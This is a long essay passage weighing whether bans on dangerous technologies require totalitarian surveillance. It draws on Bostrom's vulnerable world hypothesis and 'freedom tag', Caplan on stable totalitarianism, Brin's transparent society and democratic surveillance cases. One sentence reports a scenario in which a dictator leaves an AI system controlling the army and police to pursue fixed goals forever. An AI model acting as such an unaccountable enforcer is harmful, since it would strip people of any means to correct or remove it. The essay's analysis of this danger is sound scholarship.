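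China and Japan both suppressed widespread drug use in the 1950s. China's new communist government largely ended opium use early in the decade through mass rallies, denunciations by neighbours and executions. This supports the claim that totalitarian methods can enforce a ban on dispersed activity. Japan, however, ended an epidemic of methamphetamine use while remaining a democracy. Annual arrests for the drug fell from about 55,000 in 1954 to a few hundred in 1958, after the government increased penalties, controlled ingredients and expanded treatment. Drug use later returned in both countries.

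### How far the record answers the charge

The cases differ most in who could do the banned thing and how many people wanted to.

| Ban | What enforcers mainly watched | Could a small group do it? | Demand | Notable breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium, plutonium and large plants | No | A few governments | Iraq, for most of the 1980s |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles and large plants | Yes, with money and skill | A few governments and groups | Syria, 2013 to 2024 |
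| Biological weapons | Almost nothing | Yes for some agents, with rare skill | A few governments and groups | Soviet Union, 1970s to about 1992 |
| Heritable gene editing | Clinics and research funding | Yes, with a skilled team | Small so far | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| CFCs | Producers and trade | Yes, with a small factory | Large until substitutes arrived | Eastern China, from about 2012 |
| Drugs | People, homes, vehicles and telephones | Yes | Hundreds of millions of users | Constant |

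Only the ban on drugs led free countries to search and wiretap private citizens on a large scale. The other bans show that banning a technology doesn't always require totalitarian surveillance. They are weaker evidence about the technologies Joy wanted to relinquish, because inspectors could limit nuclear weapons by tracking uranium, and few people have ever wanted to start a plague. Governments also tend to sign treaties they think they can enforce, so existing treaties make enforcement look easier than it is.

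The relevant precedent depends on what a government bans. A ban on designing plagues or free-living replicators would resemble the weapons treaties, because few people would be willing to break it and many of their colleagues would be horrified if they did. A ban on all of genetics or nanotechnology would also outlaw possible cures, and enforcing it would be more like the war on drugs, as Postrel's argument about motives implies. The record therefore favours narrow bans on things hardly anyone wants.

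The history of past bans gives much less reassurance about bans that must prevent every violation. Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union each deceived other countries about their weapons for years, and the world survived because those weapons did not spread around the globe by themselves. No past ban has had to prevent every violation of a rule that small groups could easily break.

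## The case for universal surveillance if anyone could cause a catastrophe

Suppose a new technology let a few people with ordinary equipment cause a disaster on the scale Joy feared. Some philosophers who have considered this possibility agree with his critics that the authorities would have to stop nearly everyone, and that this would mean watching people in private. But they don't rule out such surveillance, because they think it might be better than the disaster.

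Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known version of this case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that nobody has drawn one yet to luck rather than care.

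Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if an atomic bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and some glass, instead of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining spreads the secret. If the American government closes every physics department, the expelled students will wonder what the danger is, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover it anyway. Governments could seize batteries and ban glass, but they could not do without metal, and broken glass would lie around for years. Bostrom expects that after several cities had been destroyed, there would be paid informers, frequent raids on homes and executions on the spot for possessing banned materials.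 He calls this the optimistic version; in the pessimistic one, order collapses until nobody can put a bomb together.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which describes the world today, has three parts:

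- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

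### Watching individuals and restraining states

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability, and only one of them makes the close watching of individuals central.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people able to do it | Watching individuals |
| 2a | A nuclear stand-off in which striking first is safe | Powerful states | Control over states |
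| 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Millions of people who each do slight damage | Agreement between states, with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | A physics experiment with a hidden flaw that destroys the planet | People who believe it is safe | Caution, which may not be enough |

In the warming example, a government can fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape. Surveillance at home does little to stop a state from launching missiles. Bostrom thinks it could make war more likely, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

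Type 1 vulnerabilities can also require control over states. If one person could start a plague that killed billions, a single country that did not watch its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that such a country would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it refused surveillance because its constitution protected privacy.

He finds relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising" as an alternative in its general form, by which he means stopping nearly all invention everywhere. That is much broader than Joy's proposal to give up parts of three fields. He favours narrower limits, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build. But he does not rely on these limits, because they would cover only some of the possible dangers and might protect people only for a time. Slowing a destructive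 technology is not a lasting solution if the defence against it is much harder to develop.

Postrel and Kurzweil treated surveillance as a consequence of a ban, which a society could avoid by letting research continue. Bostrom instead thinks surveillance might make it safe to continue research. If he is right about the danger, a society could not avoid surveillance by rejecting relinquishment, and an early ban might even be less intrusive.

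### The freedom tag

To show what really intensive monitoring might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell. It works as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions.
2. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers.
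3. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
4. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
6. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police can make an arrest.

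People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors monitor the officers. Encryption would not protect anyone's messages, because the tag would capture what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

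Bostrom calculates that a system costing about $140 per person per year could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 figure is a price at which the tags would be affordable, not an estimate of what they would cost in 2019. For the 7.7 billion people alive that year, the total comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was a little over 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom thinks savings on police, courts and prisons would probably exceed the cost.

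Much of the actual cost would depend on the number of false alarms. If there were 8 billion wearers and an officer spent five minutes on each alert, one false alarm per person per year would occupy about 370,000 full-time officers. At one per person per day, the system would need about 135 million officers, and the $140 a year for each wearer would have to pay for 30 hours of an officer's time as well as the equipment.

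### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom's case for the panopticon is "pro-tanto", meaning that other considerations could outweigh it, but people often describe the panopticon as his plan. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented it as a one-size-fits-all antidote. When a reader objected, the essay's author admitted to having been "a little sloppy" and agreed that the essay elsewhere correctly describes Bostrom's case as "pro-tanto".

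Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives us a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that can be outweighed, to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He claims that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should strengthen them. He also thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he considers it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways a government could use it.

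His immediate suggestions are more modest. He wants closer tracking of materials and equipment in biotechnology, background checks for staff in some laboratories, and better protection for whistleblowers. Companies could also make DNA to order under close supervision, so fewer people would need their own synthesis machines. These are mostly forms of inspection, and they fit Joy's proposal quite well.

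Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball may be a mistake, because a blogger could turn a published result into a recipe for mass destruction within days, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. One answer would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. As a safeguard, he suggests designing the system to work only when several independent parties agree and to show each official only what the job requires. He doesn't claim to know whether this would work, but says some added risk of totalitarian rule might be worth accepting.

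### Does anyone have a right to privacy?

Seven years earlier, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had reached a similar view of the danger in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They based it on the claim that doing harm is much easier than doing good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. In an earlier article, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they compared a life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all the cards are in place and falls when someone removes one. They expected that "perhaps millions" of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth during this century.

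Liberal democracies are exposed to this danger because they give their citizens so much freedom. Crompton (2014), in *Book Review*, summarises the dilemma in Persson and Savulescu's book. These countries would need stronger security, but that would mean giving up privacy, one of their basic characteristics. Persson and Savulescu are also pessimistic about how democracies handle slower threats. Their article *Moral Enhancement*, drawn from the book, argues that voters care too little about distant people and future generations to accept tough climate policies.

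The book denies that people have a moral right to privacy. *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu's later reply to a critic, defines this right narrowly, as a right that other people not acquire true beliefs about you. They argue that breaking into your house to learn something may violate your rights, and so may using the information against you, but merely knowing it does not. They give the example of an all-knowing and morally perfect God. If knowledge alone violated a right to privacy, such a being would wrong everyone and so could not be morally perfect, yet the idea of such a being seems consistent.

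The example works less well for governments, which are not morally perfect. Persson and Savulescu accept that the law may protect privacy for the common good. They would let a state ban stalking, for instance, because someone who follows another person for weeks probably plans to misuse what he learns. By the same reasoning, if officials are likely to misuse what a freedom tag records, the law should forbid the tag. Their argument removes one objection to universal surveillance but leaves the practical objection that officials would abuse it.

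Sotala (2012), in *Book review*, complains that the book dismisses the right to privacy in four pages and considers only two defences of it, that spying violates property rights and that it makes people uncomfortable. Sotala thinks the better defence is that privacy lets people do harmless things for which others would punish them, and gay people have long had to rely on it for this reason. Under constant observation, people would avoid anything that might look odd. Ordinary behaviour would then start to look suspicious too, and society would become more conformist. Sotala thinks the resulting unhappiness could outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks.

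Persson and Savulescu put most of their hope in *moral enhancement*, which uses drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods, along with education, to make people more altruistic and fair. Bostrom sees little promise in this against type 1 dangers, because if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, halving the number of people who want to attack may not prevent it.

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) calls the argument for surveillance an important argument against liberty that is hard to answer, even though he is a libertarian philosopher. He expects technology to keep getting more powerful and cheaper while remaining open to misuse, until one person can destroy everything. With 8 billion people, he says, somebody will. He doubts that governments could foresee every threat well enough to restrict it or defend against it, which leaves a third option, ending privacy, especially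 for officials. He lists "a better alternative" as a fourth option and asks his readers to fill it in.

### When targeted policing stops being enough

Huemer's conclusion depends on how many people are able to do the harm, how many of those are willing, and how much damage each attempt does. Multiplying these together gives the expected harm:

*Expected deaths a year = people able × fraction who try each year × fraction the police miss × deaths per attempt*

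Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose that one in every ten million people able to cause a catastrophe attempts it each year, and that every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it.

| Case | People able | Attempts a year | Deaths per attempt | Expected deaths a year if police stop none | If they stop 90% | If they stop 99.9% |
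|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car into a crowd | 1 billion | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 200 | 2 |
| A plague that takes rare skill | 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A bomb anyone can build | 1 billion | 100 | 500,000 | 50 million | 5 million | 50,000 |
| A plague anyone can make | 1 billion | 100 | 100 million | More than the world's population | 1 billion | 10 million |

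In the car example, almost anyone can attack, but nobody thinks that drivers should wear cameras around their necks, because each attack does limited damage. The skilled plague is far deadlier, but the police have only 10,000 people to consider. They could vet these people, supervise their laboratories and control their supplies. Tagging all of them would cost only $1.4 million a year at Bostrom's price, and nobody else would have to wear a tag. Bostrom mentions a similar compromise, where only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags.

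Targeted policing fails when the list of people to watch includes almost everyone. Suppose the world could tolerate one successful attack a century, and that every 100,000 people able to attack would make one attempt in that time. With 100,000 such people, the police would not need to stop any attempts. With a million, they would need to stop 90 per cent, with 10 million 99 per cent, and with a billion 99.99 per cent. If tips, purchase records and ordinary detective work can stop 90 per cent, they are enough until about a million people have the ability. If people are ten times as willing to attack, that limit falls to 100,000.

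The chance of detection also depends on how many people a plot needs. If each member has a 20 per cent chance of giving it away, a lone attacker escapes notice 80 per cent of the time, a team of five 33 per cent and a team of 20 about 1 per cent. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if a crude nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the same effort produced a plague that killed billions, he expects civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. The police would have the same chance of catching each team, but missing a single team in the second case could lead to billions of deaths.

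Universal surveillance also does harm, which can go into the same calculation. Suppose it makes life 1 per cent worse for each of 8 billion people, through the caution and conformity that Sotala describes. That is equivalent to losing 80 million years of life annually, or about 2 million deaths if each death takes away 40 years. Universal surveillance is then worthwhile only if it saves at least 2 million more lives a year than targeted policing would. If targeted policing stops 90 per cent of attempts and universal surveillance stops 99.9 per cent, surveillance is worthwhile against the bomb anyone can build, where it saves nearly 5 million more lives a year. It falls far short of the threshold for the plague that takes rare skill. If it made life 3 per cent worse, it would not be worthwhile against the bomb either.

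These calculations assume a known technology. Bostrom's case for a general system relies more on dangers nobody has identified, against which partial measures look weaker. He doesn't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. He estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers might then reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. These figures follow if the range covers three to six orders of magnitude, since halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 orders of magnitude. By the same reasoning, police who stopped 90 per cent of attackers would reduce their number by one order of magnitude and the risk by only about 17 to 33 per cent.

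### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

The hypothesis is very hard to refute because it says that a black ball will appear "at some point" if technology keeps developing. Another century without one would not prove it false. This matters because Bostrom makes the strength of his case depend on how probable the hypothesis is but gives no way to estimate that probability. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

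There is no evidence from other civilisations that might help test Bostrom's hypothesis. Nielsen (2023) opens notes on Bostrom's paper with a 1978 passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan. Sagan wrote that the absence of visible aliens tempts people to conclude that there are at most a few advanced civilisations elsewhere, either because ours is one of the first or because all of them soon destroy themselves. He called such despair "quite premature". The absence of visible aliens would support Bostrom's hypothesis only if self-destruction explained it, and nobody knows whether it does.

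Claims about particular technologies are much easier to test than the claim that the urn contains a black ball. Researchers can find out, for example, how much skill and equipment it takes to make a given virus. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. If such a map were possible, governments could use narrow bans and targeted policing instead of watching everyone. But they would have to keep the map from potential attackers, who could use it to find dangerous technologies.

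Critics can also complain that Bostrom says too little about resilience. He does want protective technologies, such as disease monitoring and better air filters, to arrive before the dangers they protect against, but his four general ways to make the world safe are restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing and global governance. In the formula above, reducing the deaths from each attack works as well as stopping attacks. If vaccines and clean air cut a plague's death toll from 100 million to 1 million, they save as many lives as police who stop 99 per cent of the attackers. Vaccines and clean air also help against accidents and natural epidemics.

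A defence only helps if it exists before the attack and works against it. Persson and Savulescu point out that the campaign to eradicate smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone could release a modified virus in the major airports far more quickly. Huemer thinks that attackers generally have the advantage, and gives the example of the Cold War, when it was cheaper to build more missiles than to build a system to shoot them down. Missile defence is weak evidence about disease, though, because one filter or vaccine can protect against many attempts.

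Preventive policing is least reliable against insiders. Software could probably learn to recognise someone assembling a forbidden device from glass, metal and a battery. But a scientist who grows a dangerous virus for a vaccine makes much the same movements as one who plans to release it. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, had legitimate reasons to handle anthrax at work. The people who run the state are even harder to police. Bostrom notes that during the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, the plotters at one point held all three of the briefcases that controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. A freedom tag on every Soviet citizen would not have helped, because the plotters included the head of the KGB, who would presumably have controlled the monitoring stations.

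A surveillance system could add to the danger if those who control it abuse their power or make it permanent. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he thinks refusing to build such a system might not reduce the risk of tyranny, because a government might build a worse one in a panic after the first city was destroyed. He suggests that a careful project begun in calmer times could prevent that.

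## Whether monitoring on this scale leads to totalitarian rule

Bostrom hoped that people who designed a monitoring system carefully, in calm times, could keep it out of the wrong hands. This conflicts with the fourth premise of the surveillance charge, which is that either a state that watches everyone is already totalitarian, or a free state that starts watching everyone will not stay free.

### What separates watching from ruling

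The effect of a monitoring system on freedom depends on whom it watches, what it records, who sees the records and who can stop the people running it.

| System | Whom it watches | What it records | Who sees the records | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Operators of nuclear plants | Amounts and movements of nuclear material | Agency inspectors | The host government, by refusing entry |
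| US telephone-records programme, 2001 to 2015 | Customers of the big phone companies | Numbers, times and lengths of calls | Intelligence analysts | Congress and the courts, once they know enough |
| The Stasi, East Germany's secret police | Anyone, but mainly suspected opponents | Letters, calls, friendships, gossip | The secret police and the ruling party | Nobody outside the party |
| Bostrom's freedom tag | Everyone | Nearly everything people see, say or type | Monitoring officers, under supervision | Several independent parties, if the safeguards hold |

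Watching everyone does not by itself make a state totalitarian. The Stasi recorded far less than freedom tags would. It steamed open letters and recruited neighbours as informers, but never heard most conversations in the country. East Germany was a dictatorship because no judge, newspaper or rival party could stop the Stasi.

Surveillance technology is common in free countries. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment surveyed 176 countries in 2019 and found that 51 per cent of advanced democracies were using AI surveillance, such as facial recognition, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Rich countries can afford more equipment, which probably explains much of the difference. The survey recorded whether a country had such systems, not how intrusive they were.

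A country can, however, lose a good deal of freedom without becoming totalitarian. Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, before and after newspapers revealed American internet surveillance in June 2013. Views fell suddenly, although reading the articles was legal and the government had threatened no one for it. Andreas Lichter and colleagues compared places on either side of East German district borders, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched places trusted others less and earned less. If tags had similar effects, people who wore them would avoid some legal reading, trust others less and earn less, even under an honest government with independent courts.

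### Why past tyrannies ended

The best-known warning about permanent tyranny is the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), but surveillance plays only a small part in it.

Caplan thinks totalitarian governments want to change how people behave, and use terror because people do not want to change. Such governments were very secure as long as their leaders believed in this goal. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was secure even while they were starving millions of people. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war.

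Totalitarian regimes were most vulnerable when a new leader took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping largely dropped Mao's ideology, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms went further than he intended. Caplan attributes much of this to the example of freer countries. Senior officials were the people most likely to see foreign countries, and they lost faith in their own society when they saw that freer ones were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by isolating itself, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until one of them can overthrow it at little risk.

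A totalitarian world government would not have this problem. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate safely because it would have no rivals. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

Better surveillance would help a totalitarian regime find dissenters, but Caplan thinks it is unlikely to make the regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The officials who endangered it hid their doubts until they reached the top, and cameras would not have exposed them. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify doubters, and about life-extension technology that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

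The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that automated monitoring of public places and the internet may make totalitarian regimes far more stable than earlier ones, though he adds that encrypted messages also help rebels. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours quotes him in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

North Korea gives both sides some support. It has lasted longer than the Soviet Union did and has passed power from father to son twice, so a regime that shuts out the world can manage succession for at least three generations. Baek (2024), in *Digital Architecture of Control*, argues that surveillance technology is now central to how the regime suppresses dissent and keeps out foreign influence. If so, surveillance can protect a regime from the outside examples that Caplan thinks undermine it. But the North Korean regime was decades old before it had these tools, and it did not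 arise from a free country building a monitoring system and losing control of it.

Caplan puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and then last at least 1,000 more at 5 per cent. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these are guesses, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is only one observation. But the 250-fold difference between the last two estimates shows that he fears a single world state. If the only two possibilities were no fall in the number of countries and a fall to one, his overall figure would imply about a one in five chance of such a state.

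80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a later article, puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1 per cent. This is consistent with Caplan's estimate of 5 per cent over ten centuries, which is about 0.5 per cent per century if the risk is constant. The article also describes a way round the succession problem that Caplan did not consider. A dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and police, with instructions to pursue the same goals for ever.

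Applied to relinquishment, Caplan's chapter gives more reason to fear political union than to fear inspectors. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will persuade countries to unite, and that their union will be more dangerous than the threats they were warned about. He grants that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. On the economics site Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect.

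### Tools that would stop everyone

Robert Freitas, who works on medical uses of nanotechnology, gave a different reason for pessimism in his 2006 essay *What Price Freedom?*. He argued that tools able to stop every terrorist would also stop every resister. Both plan in secret to break the law, and a system that reliably detects such plans will do so whether the law is good or bad. People who hid runaway slaves in nineteenth-century America broke federal law, and perfect enforcement would have stopped them all.

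In Caplan's history, rebels rarely brought down a totalitarian state, so this loss looks smaller in one respect. Resistance matters more earlier, when a government is testing how much it can get away with.

Freitas's argument also depends on what the tools detect. A sensor that recognises only smallpox DNA would catch a terrorist growing smallpox but not someone printing leaflets, whereas freedom tags would catch both. To avoid Freitas's problem, those doing the monitoring therefore have to know in advance what to look for. That is possible when a government bans a particular thing, but not when it is guarding against the unidentified dangers that concern Bostrom.

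William Gillis, an anarchist and transhumanist, made the broadest version of the charge in a 2015 speech that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published. He asked what a government would actually have to do to control gene therapy or stop people from printing rifles. His list includes:

- confining advanced technology to single facilities under government supervision
- hidden access to everyone's devices
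- control of every communication on the planet
- raids on hackers and tinkerers
- a register of every machine that can make things
- constant surveillance of anyone with the relevant knowledge
- control of the world's resources

This, he said, would take "an authoritarianism so complete it would make Hitler and Stalin salivate".

Gillis's list is useful because it names actual measures, which the critics of 2000 mostly did not do. But he does not show that a ban would need all of them. For example, a register of DNA-making machines might remove the need to watch everyone who understands genetics. He also concedes that manufacturing is not yet spread widely enough to make suppression impossible, so some chokepoints remain.

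Gillis was arguing against democratic control of technology in general, including bans. His alternative is a society without rulers, whose members settle disputes as if each could veto the others with a nuclear weapon. That might work among people who want something from one another. But it offers little protection from the person in his example who prints an apocalyptic virus in a Seattle garage, because that person may not want anything others could offer.

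### Who watches the watchers

James Hughes, a sociologist who helped found IEET, is the kind of social democrat Gillis had in mind. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) agrees that the technologies Joy warns about are dangerous but rejects relinquishment, arguing that no government will give up technologies with so many benefits and that defensive research needs them. He wants international agencies to regulate them instead, with powers ranging from economic sanctions to military force.

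Hughes concedes that monitoring would have to be even more invasive than the IAEA's. He says that inspecting facilities "anytime, anywhere" has lost much of its value because dangerous work can now be done in very small ones. For AI, he thinks the idea of a facility is irrelevant and monitoring would have to extend throughout the world's computer networks. He wants intelligence agencies to follow scientific publications, and official reviewers to censor some research before it appears. He also endorses the geneticist George Church's proposal that every DNA synthesiser have an electronic locator, be programmed to reject dangerous sequences and be sold only to approved laboratories.

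So Hughes largely accepts the third premise, even though he is not defending a ban, but he denies the fourth. He argues that effective control requires open societies, because the worst threats come from secret military programmes and from groups that hide in closed countries. Trade unions and campaigners in a democracy can report suspicious work, whereas people under a dictatorship cannot safely organise or complain. The Soviet germ-weapons programme supports his argument, because the Soviet state had far more informers than any democracy and used its police to hide the laboratories.

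This shows that tyranny is bad for enforcement, but enforcement could still damage a democracy, and Hughes says little about who would control his agencies. A national court that can stop its own police cannot easily stop an international body with its own force. Some of his fellow transhumanists also care less about democracy than he does. Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, reports that a third of respondents to World Transhumanist Association surveys in 2005 and 2007 would not say that multi-party democracy with civil liberties was the best existing system. Some of them hoped that a benevolent AI would take over government. People with such views might accept an unaccountable monitoring agency if they thought it would keep them safe.

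In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the science-fiction writer David Brin offered a way to control the watchers. The opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future. Sauve explains in a review, *The Transparent Society, David Brin*, that both have cameras in every public place. In one city only the police can see the pictures, while in the other anyone can, and there are cameras inside the police stations too.

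Brin expects governments, criminals and the rich to find ways of watching other people whatever the law says. Secrecy rules would therefore mainly stop ordinary people from watching back, according to the description of his book in P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society*. The economist Arnold Kling reread the book after the disclosures of 2013 and wrote on Econlib that it challenges the usual libertarian view. Brin thinks liberty depends more on holding the state accountable than on keeping it weak.

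Bruce Schneier, a security expert, objected in 2008 that information is more useful to people who already have power. A policeman who learns your name can search for a reason to arrest you, but you gain no such power by learning his. Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that people won their present freedom by holding one another to account, however imperfectly. That is a fair answer where citizens can use what they learn in an election or a lawsuit. Where they have neither, Schneier's objection holds, because citizens could watch the police through cameras in the station but could do nothing about what they saw.

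Brin's remedy also fits a technology ban badly. If the public could see everything inspectors saw inside a virus laboratory, it would learn how to make the virus. The conformity that Sotala feared could also get worse, because neighbours and employers would be watching as well as the state. A more practical version would keep the laboratory closed to the public but disclose the inspectors' conduct, including how many people the agency had investigated, on what grounds, and how often it had been wrong.

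### How democracies have used their powers

Hughes and Brin both rely on outsiders to notice abuses and stop them. Several democracies have tested this.

| Power | How it spread or was misused | What checked it |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening, 1953 to 1973 | The agency opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters | A Senate inquiry in 1975 and 1976, and new laws |
| US searches without immediate notice, from 2001 | Only 51 of 11,129 requests in 2013 concerned terrorism | Little |
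| British councils' covert surveillance, from 2000 | Poole council followed a family for about three weeks over a school place | A tribunal ruling in 2010 and a law in 2012 |
| US bulk collection of telephone records, from 2001 | Secret until 2013 | An appeals court and Congress, both in 2015 |
| Polish phone spyware, from 2017 | Among the targets was the man running the opposition's 2019 election campaign | An election in 2023 and later inquiries |

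The searches without immediate notice are the clearest example of a lawful power spreading beyond its public justification, since the CIA's mail opening was secret and illegal from the start. Congress approved these searches in the Patriot Act, which it passed in response to the September 2001 attacks. Requests rose from 3,970 in 2010 to 11,129 in 2013, when 9,401 were for drug cases. The law had never limited the searches to terrorism, so courts had no grounds to object.

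The US National Security Agency's telephone records programme shows how far a surveillance power can be rolled back. An official oversight board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended bulk collection and let the agency request records for approved targets instead. This narrower system still collected 534 million call records from 40 targets in 2017, partly because it included the calls of the targets' contacts. The agency shut it down in 2019.

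Other programmes have shrunk without disappearing. The FBI searched a database of intercepted foreign communications for information about Americans roughly 3 million times in 2021. After complaints from judges and new internal rules, the figure fell to about 57,000 in 2023. A proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House of Representatives in April 2024 on a 212 to 212 tie.

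Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, introduced something closer to universal monitoring during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, recorded who had been near whom, and ministers promised to use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021, when nearly four-fifths of residents had joined, the government admitted that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime. Several European countries had chosen apps that kept the list of contacts on each person's phone, so their governments had no central list for the police to request.

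None of these countries became totalitarian, so the strong claim that large-scale surveillance turns free states into tyrannies has little support. A weaker claim is much better supported: officials will extend surveillance powers to new uses and may take a decade or more to give them up. Both conclusions rest on known cases, so they leave out any programme that was never exposed.

Many exposures of secret surveillance depended on someone secretly breaking the rules. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed them to newspapers, revealing that the bureau was spying on political groups. The FBI never caught them. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied the documents behind the 2013 disclosures without his employers noticing. Freedom tags would probably have stopped both. Freitas's argument applies here too, and more strongly than in his example of resisters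 under a tyranny, because courts and legislatures in free countries have needed such people to tell them what to stop. A system complete enough to prevent such leaks would have to replace these people with independent auditors who could see everything the watchers did.

### Surveillance without a large staff

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees for some 16 million East Germans, or one for every 180. At that rate, watching today's world would take more than 40 million full-time employees, not counting informers. Employing so many people is expensive, and it also limits the government's power, because some of them leak information or refuse orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

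AI can do much of this work in place of people, who must be paid and may refuse on moral grounds. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study by Martin Beraja and colleagues, compared more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with records of nearly 3 million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology in the months after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the economists used the fact that people protest more in good weather. Good weather increased unrest by less in places where police had already bought more of the technology.

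In 2021 the political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems. Arrests of political activists and spending on public security went up, while spending on public services went down. Xu argues that a government unsure who its opponents are has to keep everyone fairly content, but once it can identify them, it can arrest them instead.

Both studies examine a state that was already authoritarian. They show that surveillance helps such a state stay in power more easily, which counts against Caplan's doubts, though a government that prevents protests for a few years may still not survive a change of leader. They do not show that buying the same cameras would turn a democracy into a dictatorship. But the cameras make the capture of a government more dangerous. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would once have needed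 thousands of willing officers, and might now need only control of a system his predecessors built to enforce a ban.

### Treaties and world government

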